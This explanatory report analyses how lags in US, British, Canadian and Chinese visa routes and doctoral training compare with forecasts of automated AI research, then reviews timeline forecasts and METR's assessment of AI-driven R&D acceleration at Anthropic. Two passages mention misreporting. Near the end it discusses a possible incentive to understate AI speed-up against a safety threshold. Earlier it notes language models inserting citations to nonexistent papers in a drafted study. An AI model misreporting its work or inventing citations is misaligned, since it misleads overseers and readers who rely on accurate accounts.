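# Timing immigration and education investments against forecasts of automated AI research

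## What is being decided, and by whom

Countries that want more research on artificial intelligence (AI) usually try to get more AI researchers. They give foreign researchers the right to settle, train new ones to doctoral level, and run fellowships and recruitment schemes that draw people into the field or the country. These measures take money and political effort at the start, while the benefits are spread over a researcher's working life. Forecasts that AI systems will take over AI research, some of them for the early 2030s or sooner, put part of that benefit in doubt, because a researcher who starts work in 2034 may find that software has been doing the job for years. Legislators, universities and students have to decide now how much weight to give such forecasts.

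### A doctorate that ends in 2034

The United States Congress faces a decision of this kind. On 12 November 2026 Vince Fong, a Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, introduced a House bill for a five-year pilot of faster doctoral programmes in AI, quantum science, semiconductors and other new technologies. EdexLive's *US Bill proposes fast-track PhD pilot for citizens and permanent residents* reports that the bill would authorise $250 million over fiscal years 2028 to 2032 and would support only citizens, nationals and permanent residents. A companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Promoting High-skilled Doctoral Talent Act of 2026* (2026), has been in committee since the summer. Because an authorisation only permits spending, Congress would have to pass the bill and then provide the money separately.

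Suppose it does both without delay. Fiscal 2028 begins in October 2027, and universities would then need time to win awards and design courses, so the first students might enrol in autumn 2028. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, is already preparing courses that run from bachelor's degree to PhD. Its call for proposals, *Accelerated Bachelor's to PhD (AccelPhD)*, has a first deadline in March 2027. The agency's accelerated tracks take six years, according to *NSF Launches Major STEM Initiatives*. If courses under the House bill took as long, their first graduates would start work in 2034. The energy secretary could keep making new awards for five years after the first one, so the last students might finish close to 2040. Some AI companies, meanwhile, aim to automate AI research before 2030.

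The bill would require an accelerated programme to take at least one academic year less than a comparable one at the same university. If the companies hit their targets, saving that year would not change whether the graduates or automated AI research arrives first. Subramanyam argues that the bill is needed because the country lacks scientists, engineers and mathematicians, but a shortage in 2026 supports the bill only if there is still one in 2034.

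### What the money buys

Permanent residence is the right to live and work in a country indefinitely. In the United States it is called a green card, and holders can change jobs freely. Recipients are already trained, so the benefits of granting one are that they stay in the country and can choose their work more freely. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that argues for more skilled immigration, explains in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) that a long queue for green cards keeps some researchers in academia who would rather join or start a company. This happens because universities have easier access than companies to the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. Immigrants had founded or co-founded 66 per cent of the 50 American AI start-ups on a 2019 list of promising ones.

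That figure shows that immigrants matter to the industry, but not how many companies one more green card would produce. The same IFP page reports that at least 65 per cent of every class of foreign science and engineering PhDs since 2000 has stayed in the country, which means that many recipients of a new green card would have stayed anyway. The card adds the work of those who would have left, plus whatever the others do better once they can change jobs freely.

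Funding doctoral training adds a researcher to the workforce, along with the research the student does during the degree. Costs vary widely. The Department of Energy is offering up to $100 million for an initial cohort of about 100 fellows on four-year doctorates (*Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership*, 2026). If all of the money went to that cohort, it would come to about $1 million per fellow, including the cost to universities of building new programmes. A separate four-year NSF pilot puts $47 million towards more than 250 students, or under $190,000 each, and universities and companies add their own contributions. In India, the stipends listed in Business Today's *IndiaAI Fellowship Programme opens for AY 2026 27* add up to 4.5 million rupees over five years, before research grants.

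Talent programmes are a looser group, and they vary widely in how soon they produce results. Most take people who already have skill or promise and steer them towards a field, an employer or a country. Google's charitable arm is giving $13 million, along with computing power and mentoring, to a fellowship whose 2026 class is 148 doctoral students in 38 countries (Rojas, 2026, *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research*). At less than $90,000 a student, the funding probably affects what people work on more than how many researchers there are. Recruitment schemes target fully trained researchers. IFP wants the Defense Department to identify leading AI scientists abroad, including some at Chinese laboratories, and recruit them, and such recruits could be useful within months of arriving. NSF, by contrast, is spending $30 million over four years on mathematically gifted children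 from the third grade upwards, and a child in third grade in autumn 2026 will leave school in 2036.

### Who decides

No single body makes any of these investments. The Energy Department, for example, designed its fellowship and has planned $20 million for fiscal 2027, but the other $80 million depends on what Congress appropriates in later years. Under the terms of the department's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026), universities have to apply and design the four-year doctorate. A national laboratory or research facility has to take each fellow for one placement, and a company has to take them for another. Students have to choose the fellowship over a salaried job. Each of these parties can refuse, and each has different things to gain and lose.

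Legislators spend public money on education and get credit when they announce it, several elections before the first students it funds finish their theses. Only legislators can raise the number of green cards. Agencies control procedure, where changes are less visible but faster. The Labor Department keeps a list of shortage occupations for which employers face less paperwork in the green card process, and IFP says nobody has updated it since the 1990s. IFP also argues that the government could reissue more than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorised and nobody used. Agencies can make such decisions easily, but the next administration can reverse most of them.

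A university gets much of its return on doctoral students early, because they teach and run experiments from their first years and it has no claim on what they produce after they leave. It could therefore benefit from a programme even if every student graduated too late to contribute before AI automates research. Its risk is in supervisors and buildings, which it cannot cut quickly if applications collapse. A charitable or corporate funder carries less risk, since it can decide each year whether to support another class.

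Employers get much of the benefit of training that others mostly pay for. According to NSF, more than 65 per cent of new PhDs in engineering, the physical sciences and computing who have a definite job are going into industry. If AI makes those hires redundant in 2032, employers can stop hiring, and they will already have had several years of work from earlier recruits. Employers prefer trained people who can start next month, and hiring them usually requires a visa or a green card.

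The student bears the most concentrated risk of any of these decision-makers. A government can fund a thousand doctorates and accept losses on some of them, but the student has one career and gives up four to six years of wages to train for it. For a migrant, much of a green card's value comes from a settled home, a spouse who can work and the freedom to quit a job. Those benefits would remain if research were automated, but a government that counted only research output would place no value on them.

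So people who agreed about AI would not necessarily agree about policy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the general point that two people with identical forecasts may still choose differently because their aims, options, constraints and tolerance of risk differ.

Decisions made by different bodies can also cancel each other out. In October 2026, the same week the White House promoted the new fellowship, the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging foreign graduates $70,000 for permission to work after their degree, and another $30,000 for the extension open to those in science and engineering. NDTV's *Trump Makes $100 Million Push To Train American Scientists* also reports that admissions to PhD programmes fell 15 per cent that year. Foreign students made up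 nearly 40 per cent of science and engineering PhD students in 2024. In *After his university cutbacks, Trump announces $100 million for STEM researchers* (Nadworny, 2026), Noam Ross, who helps run a project that tracks federal research grants, compares the programme to planting a tree where someone had just burned down a forest. His comparison is fair in one respect, because a hundred fellows increase the supply of researchers only if other decisions remove fewer than a hundred.

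In the same White House package, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in computing credits and AI tools for government science, according to *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. That is 24 times the fellowship's planned budget. I would not read much into the ratio, since providing computing can cost the firms that sell it less than the list price, but research agencies can already weigh supporting researchers against using AI.

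### Lag, timelines and kinds of automation

The lag of an investment is the number of years between the decision and the first useful work that would not have happened otherwise. The House bill's lag is about eight years if useful work means a graduate's first job, and somewhat less if the students' own research counts. For a green card, the lag ends when the holder does something the old visa would have prevented, such as leaving a university to found a company. A green card produces no such work if the holder would have stayed in the same post either way.

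An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability. It is best given as probabilities over a range of years, because a single date doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. The choice of capability matters just as much. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two questions sound similar. A decision-maker who relies on "the expert forecast" without checking which capability it covers could use it to justify very different policies.

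Decisions about researchers depend on which of three levels of AI capability is being forecast. At the lowest level, AI assists research while people direct and check it. Sarma and colleagues produced their study this way. Language models drafted most of the text from the lead researcher's outlines, and the human team corrected it, in some cases removing citations to papers that did not exist. Such assistance can make a trained researcher more valuable, because someone has to know what to ask for and what to throw out. At the next level, an automated coder can do all the programming in an AI company without necessarily setting the direction of research. It would replace a large part of many junior researchers' daily work and leave the choice of problems to people. At the highest level, an automated AI researcher can do the whole job, including choosing what to study. Only this last system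 threatens the entire return on a doctorate, so a scholarship committee can learn much less from a forecast of either of the other two than it may seem.

Sarma and colleagues also separate the demonstration of a capability, its deployment, and the wider social change that follows, and they allow each its own timetable. The delay between demonstration and deployment will vary by employer. A company that builds an automated researcher can use it on its own problems at once, but a public laboratory may have to wait for a release, a budget and a security review, and it still needs its staff in the meantime. The relevant date for an investment is therefore when AI takes over the work at the place where the researcher it supports would be employed.

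### Three answers, and the steps to a decision

People who take these forecasts seriously have drawn three broad conclusions. One is to invest regardless of timelines, because the forecasts are unreliable and a country that stops training researchers will regret it if AI arrives later than forecast. Another is to shift to investments that produce results quickly, which favours keeping and recruiting researchers who are already trained over starting new ones on a long course. The third is to stop investing, in the belief that human researchers will not be needed.

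Sarma and colleagues come close to the first answer when they recommend that investment in innovation continue whatever one believes about timelines. They also say that changes to the workforce can wait for visible effects in the labour market. A doctoral programme falls under both headings, so their advice does not settle the matter, and waiting for visible effects is awkward when the response takes six years to produce its first graduate. None of the three answers can be right for every route and every decider. To choose between them in a particular case, a decider has to work through roughly the following:

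1. Settle whose costs and benefits count. A minister and a student can look at the same doctorate and correctly reach opposite conclusions.
2. Estimate the lag, and leave out whatever would have happened without the investment.
3. Pick the level of automation that would displace this particular researcher, and put a probability on its being in use in each coming year.
4. Estimate how much of the researcher's yearly value would survive after that.
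5. Add up the value of the working years on both sides of automation, allowing for the chance of each outcome, and compare the total with the cost.
6. Find out which parts of the commitment can wait, and write down in advance what evidence would change the plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two such triggers: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research.
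7. Look at what else the same budget is paying for. A long doctorate may be a poor bet taken alone and still be worth funding if everything else in the budget assumes that AI arrives early.

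## How long each route takes to produce a working researcher

Most people waiting for an employment-based green card already live and work in the United States, and many have done research there since they were students. On paper, the green card is one of the slowest ways to gain an AI researcher, since a scientist born in India whose employer starts an ordinary application today could still be waiting in the 2040s. But a legislator who counts the whole wait as lag, and compares it with a forecast of automated AI research, will overestimate the delay, because the research begins years before the card is issued.

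### The steps to a green card

An employer normally begins with labour certification. It asks the Labor Department for the going wage, advertises the job, and applies for a certificate stating that no qualified American worker was available. In 2025 the department took about sixteen months to decide an unaudited application, and the wage request and advertising took at least another six. Employers filling jobs on the department's list of shortage occupations skip the advertising and most of the delay.

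Next the employer petitions U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) to place the worker in a preference category. Three categories matter for researchers. EB-1 is for people of extraordinary ability, outstanding professors and researchers, and some multinational managers. EB-2 is for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability, and EB-3 is for other professionals and skilled workers (Chadha 2026, *US Green Card wait*). A new PhD with a job at an AI company would usually go into EB-2.

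A priority date sets each worker's place in the queue. It is normally the day the Labor Department received the application for certification, so the sixteen months that certification takes count as time in the queue. If the category needs no certification, the priority date is the day USCIS received the petition.

The queue exists because Congress limits the number of visas. *EB 2 vs EB 3* (Business Today, 2026) gives the two main rules: a worldwide level of at least 140,000 employment-based visas a year, and a general limit for each country of 7 per cent of the combined employment and family totals. Spouses and children count towards the 140,000. Each of the three categories gets 28.6 per cent of the visas, or about 40,000. The country limit goes by country of birth, so a Canadian citizen born in Mumbai waits in the Indian queue. The 7 per cent limit, applied to EB-2 alone, would give one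 country about 2,800 visas a year, although India can also receive visas that other countries leave unused.

Every month the State Department publishes a Visa Bulletin with a cut-off date for each category and country. Once the cut-off passes a worker's priority date, the worker can get final approval, either inside the United States through adjustment of status or at a consulate abroad.

### Current waits

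The cut-off dates below come from National Law Review's *November 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026). The State Department left them all unchanged in December, according to Business Standard's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026). The figures in brackets show how long before 1 December 2026 each date falls.

| Category | Most countries | Mainland China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | No queue | 1 August 2023 (3.3 years) | 1 February 2023 (3.8 years) |
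| EB-2 | 1 April 2025 (1.7 years) | 1 October 2021 (5.2 years) | 1 November 2013 (13.1 years) |
| EB-3 | 15 June 2024 (2.5 years) | 22 January 2022 (4.9 years) | 22 January 2014 (12.9 years) |

These gaps show how long ago the people now getting approval joined the queue. The Indian Express, in *US visa bulletin November 2026* (2026), warns that they don't show how long a new applicant will wait. For Indians joining EB-2 now, the wait is probably far longer than 13 years. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, used USCIS data from November 2023 to count about 419,000 approved EB-2 petitions for Indians, not including spouses and children. At 2,800 visas a year, it would take about 150 years to give visas to those workers alone. That figure is not a forecast, because many of them will qualify for EB-1, marry a citizen or leave, and unused visas will help others. Even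 so, someone born in India who joins the EB-2 queue in 2026 has little chance of getting a green card by 2040.

The shorter waits may not last either. In the December bulletin, the State Department says it moved dates forward because recent security measures had slowed the issuing of visas and it wanted to use up the year's visa numbers. It may have to move some dates back, according to Hindustan Times' *US visa bulletin December 2026* (2026). So an applicant from Britain or France benefits for now because other people cannot get visas.

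### What the wait delays

A student from Hyderabad who begins an American doctorate in autumn 2027 will probably be running experiments by 2028 and might graduate in 2033. She can then work for up to three years on post-study permission and move to an H-1B. That visa normally has a six-year limit, but a worker with an approved green card petition can keep extending it while she waits in the queue. She could do twenty years of research in the United States without a green card, and getting one in 2045 would not add to that work.

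The green card queue restricts where a researcher can work. If she changes jobs, her new employer has to file a new H-1B petition. If she moves before submitting her final green card application, the new employer usually has to repeat the labour certification too, though she keeps her priority date. If she loses her job, she has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, switch status or leave. Universities and non-profit research institutes can hire H-1B workers outside the annual limit, but a start-up cannot, so a university researcher who wants to found a company has to win a place in the yearly draw first.

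She can also lose her right to work simply because USCIS takes too long. If her employer requests an extension on time, she can generally keep working for up to 240 days past the old expiry date while USCIS decides, but then she has to stop, according to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes To End Deference To Prior Approvals* (2026). Many spouses have less protection because the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has ended automatic extensions for most work permits, as it confirmed in October 2026. A couple who lose one income for six months may well decide to work in Toronto instead.

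A green card removes these restrictions and a few others. Holders can qualify for federal fellowships that exclude people on temporary visas, as the House bill on faster doctorates does. Export-control rules treat permanent residents much like citizens, so a chip company doesn't need a licence to show them restricted technology.

Workers gain some of this freedom before they receive the green card. The Visa Bulletin has a second set of dates that determine when a worker can submit the final application, and USCIS accepted applications under those dates in November 2026. For EB-2 applicants from most countries, the filing cut-off is 15 March 2026, nearly a year later than the cut-off for approval. After filing, applicants can get a general work permit and permission to travel. Once the application has been pending for 180 days, they can also move to a similar job without starting again. For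 most nationalities, an ordinary application therefore gives some freedom to change jobs after about two and a half years: six to eight months of preparation, sixteen months of certification and six months after filing. Indians in EB-2 can file only if their priority date is before 15 January 2015.

### Applying from inside the country after May 2026

Until 2026, researchers who already lived in the United States could expect to finish the green card process there. USCIS put this in doubt with a memo dated 21 May 2026, *Adjustment of Status is a Matter of Discretion and Administrative Grace*, which describes approval inside the country as extraordinary relief and applying at a consulate abroad as the ordinary route. The agency's spokesman said that temporary residents who wanted a green card would have to go home to apply "except in extraordinary circumstances".

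DHS soon retreated from that wording. After protests from lawyers, businesses and immigrants, it described the guidance as a restatement of existing law (Samson, *Trump admin walks back green card memo as Asian backlogs loom*, 2026). By 10 June it had made clear that most applicants would not automatically have to leave and that officers would decide case by case (Mondaq, *DHS Clarifies Green Card Processing*, 2026). USCIS had still not published a list of the circumstances in which officers should send an applicant abroad.

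The memo partly exempts people on H-1B and L-1 visas (the latter for transfers within a company), who may lawfully plan to stay permanently while on a temporary visa. USCIS accepts that their applications are consistent with their status, but it does not promise approval. National Law Review's *USCIS Reframes Adjustment of Status as 'Extraordinary' Relief* (2026) advises employers that a clean record may not be enough under the new approach, and that applicants may have to show positive reasons for approval, such as their contribution to the economy. AI researchers should find that easier than most applicants. Zaman, Buchanan and Lopez, three employment lawyers, expect in *Shifting the Balance* (2026) that officers will approve applicants who bring an economic benefit or serve the national interest, but they made this prediction before there were many decisions to examine. Foreign students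 are at greater risk of denial than H-1B holders, since their visas are granted on the assumption that they will go home.

Applicants whom USCIS sends abroad can lose their pending application if they leave without advance permission, although some H, L and K visa holders are exempt. Pabian Law (2026) reports that consulates around the world are delaying green card interviews while staff train on new rules about applicants who might need public benefits. Some applicants may not get an interview at all, because the administration has suspended immigrant visas at consulates for nationals of 75 countries. National Law Review's *New USCIS Policy Memorandum Addresses Adjustment of Status Adjudications* (2026) points out that if USCIS refuses these applicants inside the country, they could be unable to get a green card by either route. When the government announced the suspension in January 2026,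 the list included Iran, Russia and Brazil but not India or China.

The courts have not settled the matter. Immigrant families, unions and advocacy groups sued in Boston on 5 October 2026. AILA, the immigration lawyers' association, helped bring the case. Its statement, *New Lawsuit Challenges Administration Policies Threatening Green Card Applicants with Family Separation*, also criticizes an August policy that lets officers refuse an application without first asking for missing evidence. In a separate case in June, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that USCIS could not indefinitely hold applications from nationals of the 39 countries under the president's travel ban, according to Law360's *Judge Slams Gov't For 'Pretextual' Immigration Filing Pause*. While the rules are this unclear, some researchers will sensibly stay on an H-1B and delay applying, which weakens the case for putting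 political effort into extra green cards alone.

### Faster routes

Post-study work permission is the fastest way to gain a researcher, because the person has just finished training and already lives in the country. The US programme, Optional Practical Training (OPT), lets foreign graduates work in their field for 12 months, and those with science and engineering degrees can apply for 24 more. The combined three years also give them several chances at an H-1B visa. *Indian students face $70,000 OPT fee under US plan* (IANS, 2026) reports that DHS counted 194,554 people on OPT and 95,384 on the science extension in 2024. The rules still apply, though DHS has proposed the large fees mentioned earlier.

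Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Employers register candidates in March, and those selected in a lottery can usually start in October. A rule that DHS finalised in December 2025 weights the lottery by pay. A job at the highest of four wage levels for its occupation and area gets four entries, and a job at the lowest gets one, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026). An AI company that pays well therefore has better odds than a small firm that hires graduates at entry-level wages. A university exempt from the limit can hire at any time of year.

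The $100,000 charge that President Trump imposed on many H-1B petitions in September 2025 mainly affects workers still abroad. A district court struck down the guidance behind it in June 2026, and an appeals court then refused to revive the charge, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) reports. Trump still extended the charge in September, to September 2027, but on 4 December Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm described it as unenforceable while the litigation continued. DHS has also proposed a fee of $103,265 on every petition under the annual limit, but that fee is not in force.

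An established researcher can avoid the H-1B lottery with an O-1A visa, which has no annual limit. This temporary visa is for people of extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics. An employer or agent has to petition, and the candidate needs either a major international award or evidence for at least three of eight criteria, which include published articles, judging other people's work and a high salary. Somebody with well-cited papers and a record of reviewing for the main AI conferences has a reasonable chance. For an extra fee, USCIS will respond within 15 business days, so assembling the evidence takes most of the time. The visa lasts up to three years at first and can be renewed.

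The EB-1 route leads straight to a green card without labour certification. Applicants with extraordinary ability can petition for themselves, while outstanding researchers need a job offer and three years' experience. Researchers from most countries face no queue, so they can submit the petition and the green card application together and may have a work permit within a year. Indian and Chinese applicants still have to wait, but a successful EB-1 petition cuts the queue for Indians from at least 13 years to about four.

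A national interest waiver lets an EB-2 applicant skip the job offer and the labour certification, but not the EB-2 queue. Time in certification already counts towards the queue, so the waiver brings final approval forward only by the months an employer would have spent on the wage request and the advertising. At current cut-offs, that is roughly half a year for most nationalities, but it makes no practical difference to Indian applicants. The waiver's larger benefit is independence from an employer, which suits somebody who wants to found a company.

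### Doctoral training

The median American doctorate takes a little under six years from entry to the doctoral programme and about seven from the start of any graduate study, according to the Survey of Earned Doctorates, the government's yearly census of new PhDs. Science and engineering students tend to finish somewhat faster than humanities students. A plan that assumes four years, as the Energy Department's fellowship does, will need either unusually well-prepared students or narrower theses.

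Many doctoral students never finish. The Council of Graduate Schools, an association of universities, followed students who entered between the early 1990s and the early 2000s and found that 57 per cent had a doctorate after ten years. The figure was 64 per cent in engineering and 55 per cent in mathematics and the physical sciences. These data are old, and dropping out matters less in AI than in most fields, because a company may hire a third-year student to do much the same research for several times the pay. Still, an agency can expect fewer doctorates than the number of places it funds.

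Students contribute to research long before they graduate. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were graduate students at Toronto when they and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that turned much of the field towards neural networks. Ian Goodfellow was a doctoral student in Montreal in 2014 when he proposed generative adversarial networks, a way of training two networks against each other. Few students do anything comparable, but doctoral students in computer science normally run experiments and write papers from their second year on. The lag of a doctorate is therefore one to three years for somebody who values research done anywhere, but about six for an employer who wants to hire a graduate.

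For foreign students, the government also has to consider whether they will stay after graduating. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that 77 per cent of foreigners who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the country in early 2017. The rate was 90 per cent for Chinese graduates and 87 per cent for Indians. Those two nationalities made up nearly half the total, so the rate for everyone else must have been about 65 per cent.

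The nationalities with the longest green card queues thus had the highest stay rates. This suggests that Chinese and Indian PhDs are the green card recipients most likely to have stayed anyway. It doesn't prove that the queue is harmless, because salaries and opportunities at home also differed, and the unhappiest may have left after 2017. If foreign students finish at the average rate, the completion and stay rates together imply that about 44 of every 100 who begin a doctorate will finish it and still be in the country some years later. Foreign students have often finished at a slightly higher rate than average.

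A visa rule could have lengthened the doctorate for foreign students. In July 2026 DHS issued a rule that would have admitted them for at most four years, so nearly every foreign doctoral student would have had to apply for more time before finishing their thesis. A federal judge struck it down on 16 November, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026), so students can again stay for as long as their course lasts.

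### Starting before the doctorate

An undergraduate programme adds about four years. A student who enters university in autumn 2027 would finish a bachelor's degree in 2031 and a doctorate of normal length in 2037. Many AI companies also hire research engineers with a bachelor's or master's degree, so a funder content with that outcome can expect useful work in four to six years. Courses that combine the two degrees shorten the path, but only for students who are sure at about eighteen that they want to do research.

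A third-grader in NSF's mathematics programme who leaves school in 2036 could complete a bachelor's degree in 2040 and a doctorate in 2046. Nobody can know which skills AI research will need from people by then, if it needs any, so the main justification for such a programme has to be how mathematics benefits the child.

### Britain, Canada and China

Britain's Global Talent visa gives researchers from the start much of the freedom that the American system grants only at the end of its process. It requires no job offer and has no annual limit. Applicants first need an endorsement, for instance from the Royal Society. Under the 2025 rules, this could take up to eight weeks, and the Home Office then usually decided applications from abroad within three weeks. Visa holders can change employers or found a company immediately, and researchers can apply to settle after three years. Most of the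 delay comes from finding work and moving.

Canada uses money as well as visas to attract researchers. Its 2025 budget set aside C$1.7 billion over 13 years to recruit more than 1,000 of them, or about C$1.7 million each. The largest part pays for research chairs, which universities compete for by nominating candidates. A professor who accepts a chair has to close a laboratory abroad and build another in Canada, so useful work may begin a year or two after the nomination. Canada gains an existing researcher, but the world as a whole may lose a few months of research because of the move.

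China opened its K visa to young foreign science and technology graduates on 1 October 2025. Applicants don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer, which removes a step that slows most work visas. But when the scheme began, the government had not explained how holders might settle permanently or whether they could take an ordinary job without a separate work permit, so someone could arrive quickly and then have to wait to start work.

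### The lags compared

The times in the table are estimates based on the rules and waits described above. They run from the day a person applies, enrols or begins a programme, and they assume that the place already exists. A new programme that needs legislation adds about two years. For green cards, "first useful work" is the first job or company that the old visa would have prevented. "Full productivity" adds one year for a trained person to settle in and two years for a new PhD, and both allowances are rough judgements.

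| Route | First useful work | Full productivity | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US post-study permission | Up to 3 months after the degree | 2 years | Work permit |
| US O-1A recruit | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 2 years | Evidence, moving |
| US H-1B, university | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 2 years | Petition, moving |
| US H-1B, company | 7 to 18 months | 2 to 3 years | Annual draw |
| EB-1 green card, most countries | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 2 years | Final application |
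| EB-1 green card, India or China | 3 to 4 years | 4 to 5 years | Queue |
| EB-2 waiver, most countries | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 3 years | Queue for filing |
| EB-2 with certification, most countries | 2 to 3 years | 3 to 4 years | Labour certification |
| EB-2 green card, China | 4 to 6 years | 5 to 7 years | Queue |
| EB-2 green card, India | Over 13 years, perhaps decades | Unknown | Queue |
| US doctorate | 1 to 3 years as a student, 6 in a job | 8 years | Length of degree |
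| US undergraduate programme | 4 to 6 years as an engineer, 10 as a PhD | 12 years | Two degrees |
| US programme for third-graders | 14 years with a bachelor's, 20 with a PhD | 22 years | Schooling |
| UK Global Talent visa | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 2 years | Endorsement, moving |
| Canadian research chair | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 3 years | Competition, new laboratory |
| Chinese K visa | 3 to 12 months | 1 to 2 years | Permission to work |

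## Turning AI forecasts into yearly odds

A funder deciding whether to pay for a six-year doctorate needs to know how likely AI is to take over the graduate's work within six years. Forecasters rarely publish that probability. Most give a median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened, and they forecast different events. The funder has to find forecasts of the right event and convert them into a probability for each year.

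### What the forecasters are predicting

The arrival of an automated AI researcher is the event that matters most for talent spending. The closest published forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027. Even then, a company might do better with both AI and human researchers.

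The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, which is far from certain. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while President Trump and the head of Nvidia did not, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The group's previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), estimated when an automated coder would arrive. Its preferred method uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks uplift minus one and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would give an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to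 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

Small changes to these guesses change the date a lot. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, brings it forward to November 2027. If the uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers about the lowest plausible value, the date becomes April 2030.

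OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company attaches no probability to this target, so a funder cannot convert it into odds.

Other well-known forecasts concern much broader abilities. In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. To count, a system must pass a long, adversarial Turing test and assemble a model car, so an AI could take over AI research and still not qualify. The median for Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI was August 2028, but a system could meet that question's criteria without being able to do research.

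The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is made up of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a LEAP report, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a professional in the top 10 per cent on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that agreement comes before 2100, the experts' median forecasts gave it a 25 per cent chance of coming by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065.

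People often quote 2050 without the condition. Multiplying the two answers gives a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the overall median moves to about 2057. Both results are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers. AI research could also be automated long before AI can do every lawyer's and accountant's job.

The panel may also underestimate the pace of progress. In its survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the best AI at the end of the year to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability. On 8 May, the testing organisation METR reported a model that could complete 3.1-hour tasks at the same reliability.

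The survey of AI researchers described earlier, with medians of 2047 and 2116, appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the research group AI Impacts collected the answers in 2023. Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of such questions can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

### How much of AI research is automated now

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose OpenAI's research priorities.

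*2027*, a personal newsletter by The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI has since rated a new model High for AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, High means roughly that every researcher gains the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is far short of replacing the researcher.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain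 the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is. Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

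A doubled pace also doesn't mean that AI does half the research. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's finding that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to model training. That limit matters more than the speed-up for a student choosing a doctorate.

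Self-measurements can be too high or too low. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small staff survey with coarse, badly framed questions.

Anthropic's public estimate in August, on the other hand, was probably too low. It put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to look fast, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at a twofold speed-up caused by AI, which gives the company a reason to report slightly less. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's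 Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold.

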